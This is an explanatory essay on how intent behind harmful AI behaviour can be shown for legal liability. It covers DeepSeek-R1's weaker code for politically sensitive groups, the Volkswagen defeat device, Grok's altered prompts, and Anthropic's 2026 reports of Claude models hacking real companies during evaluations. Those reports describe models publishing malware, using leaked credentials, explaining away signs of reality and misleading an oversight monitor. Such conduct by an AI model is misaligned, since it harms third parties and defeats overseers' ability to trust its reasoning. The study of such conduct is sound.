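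These experiments tested how readily an auditor can provoke a known kind of behaviour, not whether it can find a hidden one or explain where it came from. They had no independently established right answer, so they can't give a false-alarm rate. They matter for liability because a company may cite a low score as proof of care. If Elm's lawyers produced such a score, the rejected applicants' lawyers should ask which auditor Elm used, what material the auditor had, and whether Elm had tried other settings first.

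### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with weights that anyone can download. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

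The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. Most versions added a detail irrelevant to the task, such as the customer's business or location. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. Another language model rated the security of the code. A person checked 85 of its ratings and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

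With no added detail, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike described as "almost 50%". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote in a policy brief that the model's efficacy "declined dramatically", though almost three-quarters of the responses to the Tibet prompt had no severe flaw.

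The total of 30,250 tests also makes the Tibet figure look more certain than it is. Each version of the system prompt received only 250 responses, so 27.2% represents 68 of them. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is

√[0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)] ≈ 0.038

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 altered prompts to compare, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising even if none of the added details mattered.

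The pattern in the results is stronger evidence. CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for prompts that mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. In a follow-up, it asked the model to build a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced pages for signing up and managing accounts but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repeat of the test produced severe flaws, whereas the flaws in a similar website for a football fan club were much less serious.

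The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it planned the task in detail in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), then refused. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. Training a model to refuse a banned group's requests is a plausible way to comply with Chinese law. It doesn't follow that anyone wanted the model to give such groups insecure code.

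### Was it planted?

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that the behaviour could be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may have learned from this training to associate certain groups with something bad, and then behaved badly in general when those groups were mentioned, which would be a form of emergent misalignment.

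CrowdStrike's results give some reasons to doubt that the errors were planted deliberately, though the company didn't argue this at length. The effect was unreliable, which would make it a poor method of sabotage. Some of the errors were also useless for that purpose. In one response about a financial institution in Tibet, the code wasn't valid, so the customer would probably have noticed before using it.

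Figures that CrowdStrike released earlier, in September 2025, suggest the same. The share of flawed code was about 23% for standard requests, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, and 42.1% for requests on behalf of Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Governments almost everywhere oppose Islamic State, so the increase looks more like a general tendency to do worse work for groups the model associates with wrongdoing than a plan to harm Beijing's critics. None of this rules out sabotage, because a saboteur might accept an unreliable effect to attract less attention.

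TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reported another innocent theory, that the model had learned from worse code for some regions. Programmers in Tibet might be less experienced, for example, and the most secure code in the tests was for the United States. This theory fits Tibet better than Falun Gong, which is a religious movement rather than a place, and it fits poorly with the weaker results for Taiwan, which has a large technology industry.

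An outsider could also have planted the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories used to train DeepSeek-R1, and that the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Nothing connects that episode to the insecure code, but it shows that outsiders can plant behaviour in DeepSeek's models.

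Each explanation would imply a different state of mind at the company, and different evidence would support it.

| Explanation | DeepSeek's state of mind about the insecure code | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek planted it | Purpose | Training examples that pair these groups with insecure code, and records showing that staff ordered them |
| Side effect of political training | At most negligence, unless staff noticed or suspected it | The effect appears only after that training, with no such examples in the data |
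| Worse code for some regions | At most negligence, unless staff noticed or suspected it | The effect exists before political training, and also appears for poor regions that are not politically sensitive |
| An outsider planted it | At most negligence in checking the data, unless staff noticed or suspected it | Doctored text in public sources, with no link to the company |

Anyone with enough computing power can run some of these tests on the published weights. They could ask the model to write code for obscure regions, or for groups that are unpopular outside China but of no interest to Beijing. They could also compare Meta's original Llama with a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's responses. CrowdStrike found that this smaller model's biases were often more extreme than R1's. If the original Llama lacks them, they probably came from R1's responses, though that wouldn't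 show how R1 acquired them.

DeepSeek holds the decisive evidence. Investigators could test copies of the model saved during training to see when the effect appeared, and retrain the model without the political examples to see whether they caused it. With the fine-tuning data, they could also try to trace flawed code back to its source. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) proposes summarizing the unsafe logic in a piece of generated code, then asking a language model whether each suspect training example contains the same logic.

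The method labels every matching example as backdoored, which assumes that somebody planted it, but a careless programmer's mistake could also match. To distinguish the two, investigators would need to know who supplied the example and whether similar mistakes were equally common in code unrelated to Tibet or Falun Gong.

Some commentators have drawn conclusions without such evidence. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* states that "DeepSeek knew." The passage is about censorship built into the model's weights, which the company may well have intended, but readers could easily take it as a claim about the security bugs too. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek knew about the bugs, and its test results are consistent with staff not knowing that the model wrote worse code for some groups. Ignorance would be a much weaker excuse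 for a later model if people at DeepSeek had read the findings and released that model without testing for the same problem.

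## Evidence of intent from code, records and conduct

Outsiders can't yet establish why DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for some groups, because the company holds the training records. The Volkswagen emissions scandal was easier to resolve because investigators eventually had the software and the emails of the people who ordered it.

### Code that recognized a test

American regulators test a new car's emissions by running it in place on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected these tests and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

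In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the trick operated by analysing the firmware, the built-in software of the engine's control computer. If the engine started within ordinary ranges of temperature and air pressure, the firmware treated the car as possibly being tested. It then compared the distance the car had travelled with pairs of curves, each pair giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered by that moment in a particular test. Once the distance fell outside every pair, the firmware switched to its dirtier settings. The main American city test, for example, covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds with frequent stops, so a driver who went straight onto a motorway would soon have travelled too far to match it.

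The technical documents call this function the "acoustic condition", which suggests that it controls noise. The function had no test curves in 2005 and seven pairs by 2009. An automated search found potential defeat devices of this kind in 406 of 926 firmware versions.

This code is strong evidence of purpose because checking whether a journey matches a government test serves no mechanical purpose in an engine. Somebody had to obtain the test schedules, convert them into curves and connect the result to the pollution controls. An older case was more ambiguous because the code had a plausible engineering reason. In the early 1990s General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to burn a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit. Regulators missed it because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. The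 company paid an $11 million fine.

Labels can resolve such ambiguity. Contag and colleagues also found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its exhaust catalyst less often once the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test. A timer could have many uses, but in the documents, one set of instructions is labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test.

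Even Volkswagen's code didn't show whose purpose it served. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control computers, wrote the code and that the carmakers then adjusted its settings and enabled it. In some firmware for Volkswagen's Amarok pickup, the code was present but switched off.

Volkswagen's internal records provided evidence of intent. The statement of facts attached to the company's 2017 plea agreement describes a May 2006 email in which an engineer called the function "pure" cycle-beating, or cheating on the test, and wrote that the American project absolutely could not use it. Other engineers objected that autumn. At a meeting in November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, according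 to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*.

### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose a carmaker instead trained a neural network to control the engine, with a reward for fuel economy and a penalty for pollution. Its engineers had pollution sensors only in the test laboratory, so the penalty applied only there. Training could then produce a controller that limits pollution only during laboratory tests, because this earns the highest reward. The cars might pollute as much as Volkswagen's did, but an inspector would find no test curves, no "homologation" label and no line of code with an author and a date. The engineers might not have noticed the problem.

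When there is no written rule, an investigator has to examine the training data. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, suggest that the data alone might be enough to presume malicious intent. That presumption is reasonable when the data has no innocent use. In one example, an attacker adds photographs of an intended victim to the images that a delivery drone uses to decide where to drop parcels. The presumption doesn't work for the five hiring firms, because Ash and Elm trained on the same archive.

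Schneider and Breitinger also warn that an attacker can tamper with a system, use it, and then restore the original version. Police who seize a drone afterwards, for example, would find only the original model. Investigators therefore have to establish which version was running when the harm occurred, and they may not be able to do so from the device alone.

### Weaknesses that look like mistakes

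Someone who expects an investigation can choose a method that already has an innocent explanation. In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) call this property plausible deniability, meaning how easily a weakness could pass as unintentional if found.

Their examples include a flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. In 2006 a developer disabled two lines of encryption code because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for generating secret keys. Without them, a computer could produce only 32,767 different key pairs, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Nobody noticed for about two years. Schneier and colleagues believe the developer made an honest mistake, but they still rate the deniability as high because a saboteur could have made the same edit and given the same reason.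 They give the same rating to a stray duplicate line that made Apple devices skip a security check.

By contrast, they give a low rating to Dual EC, an American standard for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency allegedly weakened. Whoever chose the standard's constants could have kept a secret number for predicting the generator's output. As with the key to the loan model's backdoor, there is no innocent reason for such a number to exist.

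A saboteur who wants deniability has to give up some control. Only the holder of the secret number could exploit Dual EC, whereas anybody could exploit Debian's weak keys. Of the five cases that Schneier and colleagues compare, the ones that gave one party exclusive control were also harder to explain away and needed more people to cooperate. Their ratings are subjective, but the trade-off makes sense for AI too. Ash's choice of a biased archive resembles the Debian edit, since a careless firm could easily have made the same choice. A secret trigger phrase would give Ash finer control over whom it rejected, but would look much worse if anyone found it.

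Because sabotage can be disguised as an accident, an innocent appearance is less reassuring, but it still isn't evidence of guilt. Real accidents nearly always look like accidents, and sabotage looks accidental at most as often, so an innocent appearance can't make sabotage more likely than it was before. An investigator who treated every plausible mistake as a sign of sabotage would misclassify many accidents.

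### Who can obtain the evidence

When the model is ambiguous, investigators need evidence from outside it, and what they can get depends on who they are. An auditor usually sees what the company has agreed to show. A regulator can legally compel the company to produce documents, often before anyone has sued. A litigant in the United States relies on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material and answer questions under oath.

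Most discovery usually happens only after a judge has let a claim proceed, so a claim about intent may fail for lack of facts that discovery would have supplied. Derek Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination against Workday failed because he had no specific facts about what the company intended. A public inquiry can obtain such facts without a claim first having to survive in court, as the royal commission into Robodebt did.

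| Evidence | Who can usually obtain it |
|---|---|
| Training data and their provenance | Auditors with the company's consent; regulators and litigants on demand, often after a dispute over privacy or trade secrets |
| Reward definitions | The same people, with less dispute over privacy because these files rarely contain personal data |
| Change logs | Auditors with consent; regulators and litigants on demand; the public, if the company publishes them |
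| Test results from before release | Auditors with consent; regulators and litigants, unless legal privilege protects the tests |
| Internal messages | Regulators and litigants; rarely auditors |
| Departures from normal procedure | Auditors, who can compare written procedures with practice; regulators and litigants, through documents and testimony |
| Who benefited | Anyone, from public information; regulators and litigants for bonus schemes and internal forecasts |
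| Conduct after the problem came to light | Anyone, for public statements and repairs; regulators and litigants for the rest |

### Records of how the model was built

The provenance of training data is the record of where each item came from, who added it and when. It can connect a suspicious pattern to a particular person, for example if one of Ash's managers replaced the archive the day after the pilot run. But it doesn't show why that person acted, and it may identify the wrong person, such as an engineer who uploaded a file for a colleague. Gaps in the record aren't necessarily suspicious, because developers collect much of their data from the web and often don't know who wrote it.

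A reward definition shows what the developers asked for, which may differ from what they wanted. The engine controller's penalty could apply only in the laboratory because the engineers meant to cheat, or because that was where the sensors were. Earlier drafts would help to distinguish the two, as with the chatbot's penalty for distress. If an earlier draft included road measurements and the engineers removed them because the cars were using too much fuel, a lack of sensors would not explain the laboratory-only penalty.

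A change log records who altered a system, when, and ideally who approved the change. A company can rewrite its own log, so one safeguard is to give an outside party a hash of each entry, a short code computed from the entry's text. If anyone later edits the entry, the hash will no longer match.

Investigators can infer the wrong motive even from an accurate date. Some Volkswagen firmware also checked whether the steering wheel had turned, which doesn't happen when a car is tested on rollers. The check was deliberate, since it made the cheating more precise, but its original purpose was to stop the cars from breaking down. According to the US Department of Justice, engineers suspected in 2012 that cars were getting stuck in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. A supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013, nearly a year before employees learned of the road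 tests that led to the investigation. Contag and colleagues noticed the check in firmware from December 2014. California's regulator was already investigating by then, so the date makes the check look like an attempt to outwit the regulator.

Pre-release test results are evidence of knowledge if someone responsible saw and understood them. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Elon Musk and his AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, over sexualized images that its chatbot Grok made of real people, including children. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company, and that managers dismissed or ignored the warnings (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). As with Cedar's manager, much depends on who received each warning, when, and how they replied.

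Selective publication can also mislead. A company may release only its good results, and an outside critic only the bad ones. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking figures for DeepSeek-R1, because the company gave an exact rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but not for Tibet in general. Investigators should ask for the results of every test, including those that found nothing.

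### Records of what people did

Internal messages are often the best evidence of what people knew, but they can make the wrong person look guilty. The engineer who wrote about "pure" cycle-beating was warning colleagues not to use the function, so the email is better evidence against recipients who carried on than against its author. Messages from safety staff need similar care, because imagining disasters is part of their job and they will also have written alarming messages about products that turned out to be harmless.

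The most damaging words, the instruction not to get caught, may never have been in a message. The US Department of Justice reports them "in sum and substance", which suggests that they came from witnesses' memories of the meeting. Witnesses may have their own interests, especially if they hope to avoid prosecution or are suing the company. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports one such lawsuit. An engineer's stake in a case is a reason to check their account against messages from the time, not to disregard it.

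A departure from procedure is informative only if the procedure is usually followed. If a company skips the review for half of its urgent changes, one more skipped review is weak evidence of intent. Following procedure does not prove innocence either. At Volkswagen, engineers took their objections to supervisors, who held meetings at which the defeat device was approved.

Evidence of who benefited can supply a specific motive. Audi's larger diesel cars injected a urea solution into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and used less of it outside tests. This allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot. But carelessness also saves money, as it did for Dogwood, which never ran a test. The beneficiary may not even have wanted the benefit. Grok once described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The answer flattered the company's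 owner, but Uren treats it as an unexpected result of imposing an ideology on a model.

People's conduct after a problem comes to light shows what they knew by then, which may be more than they knew when they caused it. As Volkswagen's lawyers prepared an order to preserve documents, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of them, many of which the company later recovered. Innocent people have less reason to delete files, but someone who had only been careless might also do it in a panic. Volkswagen's employees could not explain the defeat device as carelessness, because the emails and meetings from 2006 showed what they had known from the start.

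Repairs are also ambiguous evidence of intent. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok's images a week before New Mexico did. After a public backlash in January 2026, Grok had limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia argues that this merely made the abuse profitable (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). The company says it acted promptly to tighten its protections against "bad actors". American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier negligence or culpable conduct, partly because allowing this would discourage companies from fixing things.

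### Grok's altered prompt

An earlier episode at xAI shows how hard it can be to separate an employee's act from the company's. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions on X. A user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which it said broke its internal rules, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

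According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Such an instruction is nearly as clear as Volkswagen's test curves as evidence of intent, because somebody must have wanted that response. It is harder to find out who. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. and bypassed the company's review process, but didn't disclose who made it.

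The prompt change may not have broken any law, but the same question would arise if an unauthorized edit had caused an injury. Under the American federal rule for crimes, an act can fall within an employee's job even if it breaks company policy. But a prosecutor would have to show that the employee meant at least partly to benefit xAI, which is difficult for an edit that embarrassed the company. Under the old English rule, or California's rule for punitive damages, the rank of whoever made or approved the edit would be crucial.

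Internal records could largely resolve the question, but the public had only xAI's explanation. A log would show which account made the change and how it avoided review, and messages might show whether a superior had asked for it. Motive doesn't help much because Musk had promoted the same theory himself, so the edit could have been an order from above, an employee's attempt to please him or a prank at his expense.

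It was also the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change, which makes the excuse weaker even if it is true. In February, xAI had admitted that somebody changed Grok's prompt to shield Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, and it blamed a former OpenAI employee. After that, the company knew that one person could alter the prompt without proper review. If managers recognized this risk and didn't fix it, xAI could have been reckless about the second edit, even if a lone employee made it. If they failed to think about the risk, negligence would be the better description.

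Whoever made the edit may not have intended all of its effects. On 15 May Grok's answers also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was probably a side effect, since the altered prompt reportedly contained a general instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. If so, the person who deliberately changed Grok's answers about South Africa may only have been careless about its answers on the Holocaust.

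xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and new checks on employees' edits. It also promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. But a complete log would also have to cover the model's weights and any filters. In tests that April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Fine-tuning could have caused this, and a history of prompts would not show it.

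Published prompts have since become evidence against the company. Virginia's complaint quotes an instruction to "assume good intent", and another that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that a person is underage. The state calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The instructions show that somebody chose to make Grok permissive, but a developer might write them to stop a chatbot from refusing harmless requests. Virginia will need more than the prompts to prove that the company knew what would follow. Rankin notes that both Virginia's and Oregon's complaints draw heavily on press reports.

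### How much a document can add

Bayes' rule can combine evidence about a model with evidence about people. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose that one in every 100 models with a certain harmful behaviour is harmful by design, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. An audit then finds that the behaviour has an unusually precise trigger, which is three times likelier under deliberate design than otherwise:

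(1/99) × 3 = 3/99, a probability of 3/102 ≈ 3%

A regulator then obtains a memo in which a manager asks for the behaviour. Such a memo is 200 times likelier if the design was deliberate:

(3/99) × 200 = 600/99, a probability of 600/699 ≈ 86%

The audit result alone puts the probability of deliberate design at 3%, far short of every standard of proof. The memo raises it to 86%, which easily meets the civil standard. It is arguable whether 86% is clear and convincing. It should not be enough for a criminal conviction, because it leaves about a one-in-seven chance that nobody designed the harm. The probability would reach 95% only if the memo were 627 times as likely under deliberate design as without it.

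The multiplication is valid only if the memo is independent of the audit result, meaning it adds evidence beyond the behaviour itself. An email that only reports the trigger would not qualify, because people also write such emails about accidental faults. Counting it as separate evidence would largely count the trigger twice.

A document's weight also depends on how many messages investigators searched to find it. The ratio of 200 could mean that a limited search turns up such a memo in 40% of deliberate cases and 0.2% of the others, where it might be a joke or a clumsy phrase. If lawyers instead read every message the company ever sent, they might find something equally damning in 80% of deliberate cases and 4% of the others. The ratio would fall to 20 and the final probability to about 38%, so the plaintiff would lose even under the civil standard. A defendant's lawyer should therefore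 ask how many messages the other side searched.

The prior probability of intent matters just as much, and nobody has measured how often harmful AI behaviour is deliberate. With the original ratios, the final probability would be 98.5% if one case in ten were deliberate, but 37.5% if one in a thousand were.

The calculation also groups together every alternative to deliberate design, so the remaining 14% includes firms like Birch, Cedar and Dogwood as well as blameless ones like Elm. A memo may help prove recklessness even if it doesn't prove purpose.

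## Whether the model itself knew what it was doing

Emails and change logs show what people at a company knew. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself using software tools, also leaves a record. It lists every action and usually includes the chain of thought written before each one. If a human defendant had written such a record, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of intent. In July 2026 Anthropic read the records of three Claude models that had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and accepted their written explanation that the systems had seemed simulated. Six weeks later Anthropic decided it had trusted those explanations too much.

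### Defining intent for a machine

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) translates the legal terms into conditions that don't mention consciousness. An agent has direct intent, the counterpart of purpose, if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, expects its action to help cause the result, and aims at it. Oblique intent, the counterpart of knowledge, replaces the last condition with a requirement that the result be an almost certain consequence of something else the agent aims at.

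The hard part is deciding what a program aims at. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023) propose, roughly, that a system intends an effect if it behaves as though it chose its actions to produce that effect. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) suggested checking for intent by asking what the agent would do if the result were going to happen anyway. A burglar who breaks a window wouldn't bother if he were already inside the house, so he intended to get in. He would still break it if the neighbours were already awake, so he didn't intend to wake them.

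One objection is that models have no intentions. A language model produces likely text, so the output "I believe this is a simulation" may no more report a belief than an actor's line does. The usual reply is that these definitions concern only function. For example, a chess program protects its queen when a threat appears and leaves it alone otherwise, so we can predict its moves by treating it as wanting to keep the queen, whatever is or isn't going on inside.

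A functional definition is good enough for predicting and controlling a model, but it doesn't show that the model deserves blame. Whether a company should answer for its model's intent is a separate policy question. The definition also works best when behaviour is consistent. It doesn't settle whether a model knew that a person was real if the model answers questions as though it knew but acts as though it didn't, which happened repeatedly in 2026.

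### Four break-ins

The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration in the environment, which an outside company had built. Anthropic was also running them without the filters that normally block hacking.

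Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one of the same name and took data from it. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for software written in the Python language. Fifteen real computers installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems.
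- An unreleased research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into another company's application. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic judged these events closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Its reasons were that the instructions were wrong and that practice networks often include realistic details, so such details don't clearly prove that a target is real. Anthropic also mentioned its "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering custom of looking for faulty processes instead of culprits. That custom helps get things fixed, but a reviewer who follows it will tend to classify an incident as a mundane error until the evidence rules that out.

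By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as operational issues alone. On 9 September it published a full reassessment, which attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning meant reading evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness meant a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The reassessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's machine. The model tried to abandon its broken task eight times.

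The reassessment changed which incident looked worst. In July, Opus 4.7 stood out as the only model to continue after recognizing a real system. In September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which had usually written that everything was simulated. Anthropic was using the same logs, but it no longer assumed that the model believed what it wrote, and had tested this in four ways.

### What Mythos 5 wrote

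The first method was to read the chain of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date was in 2026. When security scanners later installed its package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

To see what the model could work out in other circumstances, Anthropic's staff showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received, by itself, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its chain of thought during the original run, Mythos 5 identified only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

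The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the fresh copies were asked directly, while the original had to raise the issue unprompted. Unlike the copies, the original also had a legitimate reason for doubt, because it had been told in its instructions that there was no internet.

But that reason should have worn off. Suppose the instruction made a simulation 99% likely, and that each sign of reality was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would then be enough to make the real internet the better bet:

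(1/99) × 2⁷ = 128/99, a probability of about 56%

The signs that the internet was real weren't fully independent, since a thorough simulation would fake many of them together. Even so, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

A chain of thought is incomplete evidence, because models don't write down everything that affects their output. It can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic gave the transcript to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, and the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When staff deleted the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's explanations had made its actions look less suspicious to the monitor, as they had to Anthropic's first human reviewers.

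### What it answered when asked

In the second method, researchers cut the transcript off partway through, insert a question, and see how the model answers. They can do this at hundreds of points without affecting the original run.

Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% well before the model published anything, and was near zero when it did. Criminal law normally requires the guilty state of mind to coincide with the act, so a prosecutor would stress the answers from when the model settled on its plan, while a defence lawyer would stress those from when it carried the plan out.

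Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% under ordinary questioning. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and reduced it to 2% or less, although it had received no new evidence.

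Leading questions can produce confessions with this method. The researchers told the unreleased model that it had explained away signs of reality and asked whether that was biased. Every answer conceded the point at least partly. The model probably was biased, since fresh copies of it judged 66% of the evidence real, compared with 31% in its own chain of thought. But language models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them, so the confession adds little to that comparison.

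### What changed its behaviour

The third method, resampling, tests the model's behaviour instead of relying on its account of itself. Researchers edit the transcript, run the model again from that point, and see whether it acts differently. If a belief was driving the behaviour, changing the evidence for that belief should change the behaviour.

Anthropic tried this just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. In about 11% of reruns with no edits, the model wrote that the target might be real. Adding signs of a real internet, such as genuine-looking certificates, raised this to 88%, but the model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns either way. Adding signs of a simulation also made no clear difference to its actions. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

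Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line in place, it never went on to publish by its original route, and in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

Reminders about the limits of the exercise worked if they were recent. These are the shares of reruns in which the model stopped:

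| Position of the reminder | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Part of the behaviour may simply reflect a model's tendency to continue the pattern of its recent text, rather than indifference or self-deception.

Resampling also has weaknesses. Another model simulates the results of each action after the edit, and its simulations may be unconvincing. The rerun also starts from a transcript full of hacking attempts, which may encourage more. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

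### Looking inside

The fourth method examines the model's internal activations. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a set of activations into a paragraph of description. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly mentioned a simulation, 44 (19%) had descriptions with some signal that the environment was real, although the nearby text expressed no such doubt. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

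Both results hint that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the 19% figure means little without knowing how often "this is real" would appear in its descriptions of a model with no doubts. Some of its descriptions also have an innocent reading. When Mythos 5 answered that its actions were harmless, the tool sometimes described it as building a justification for continuing. The model was at that moment writing an argument for why it could continue, so the tool may just have been summarizing the text. Anthropic considers these findings weak.

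### Where Mythos 5 falls on the legal ladder

Mythos 5 did not act with the purpose of harming anyone. It was trying to get the flag, and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it would have had no reason to publish the package if it had already had the flag. When it published the package, it didn't know that the security company existed. But it directly intended to access the company's database, because it chose to use the leaked credentials. The only open question about that access is whether the model knew that the database was real.

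Knowledge would require practical certainty, and the resampling results suggest the model was less than certain. It went ahead when the target was probably real and mostly held back when a statement left no doubt that it was. Recklessness therefore fits best, at least around the time the model formed the plan, when it readily acknowledged the risk if asked.

Wilful blindness is harder to establish. Mythos 5 kept writing that the systems were simulated, and if it really believed this, the *Model Penal Code*'s version of the doctrine would not apply. The *Global-Tech* version fits no better, because there is no sign that Mythos 5 avoided evidence in order to stay ignorant. It did neglect to check, as Dogwood did, and it explained away what it saw.

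Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a disposition to push on with a task, even without the awareness of risk that the legal term requires. It also described Mythos 5's assessment of its situation as negligent. A reader who took both words in their legal senses would think Anthropic had assigned the model two different levels of fault.

### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake: it assumed that a real company was part of the exercise, because the company's site was reachable from the practice network and shared the fictional target's name. It wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, and when asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. In 75% of answers it claimed to be authorized, but when asked who had authorized it, it acknowledged every time that its actions weren't permitted.

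Resampling suggests that this assumption mattered. The researchers added different pieces of information and measured how often the model still interacted with the company's system.

| Added information | Any interaction | Intrusive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

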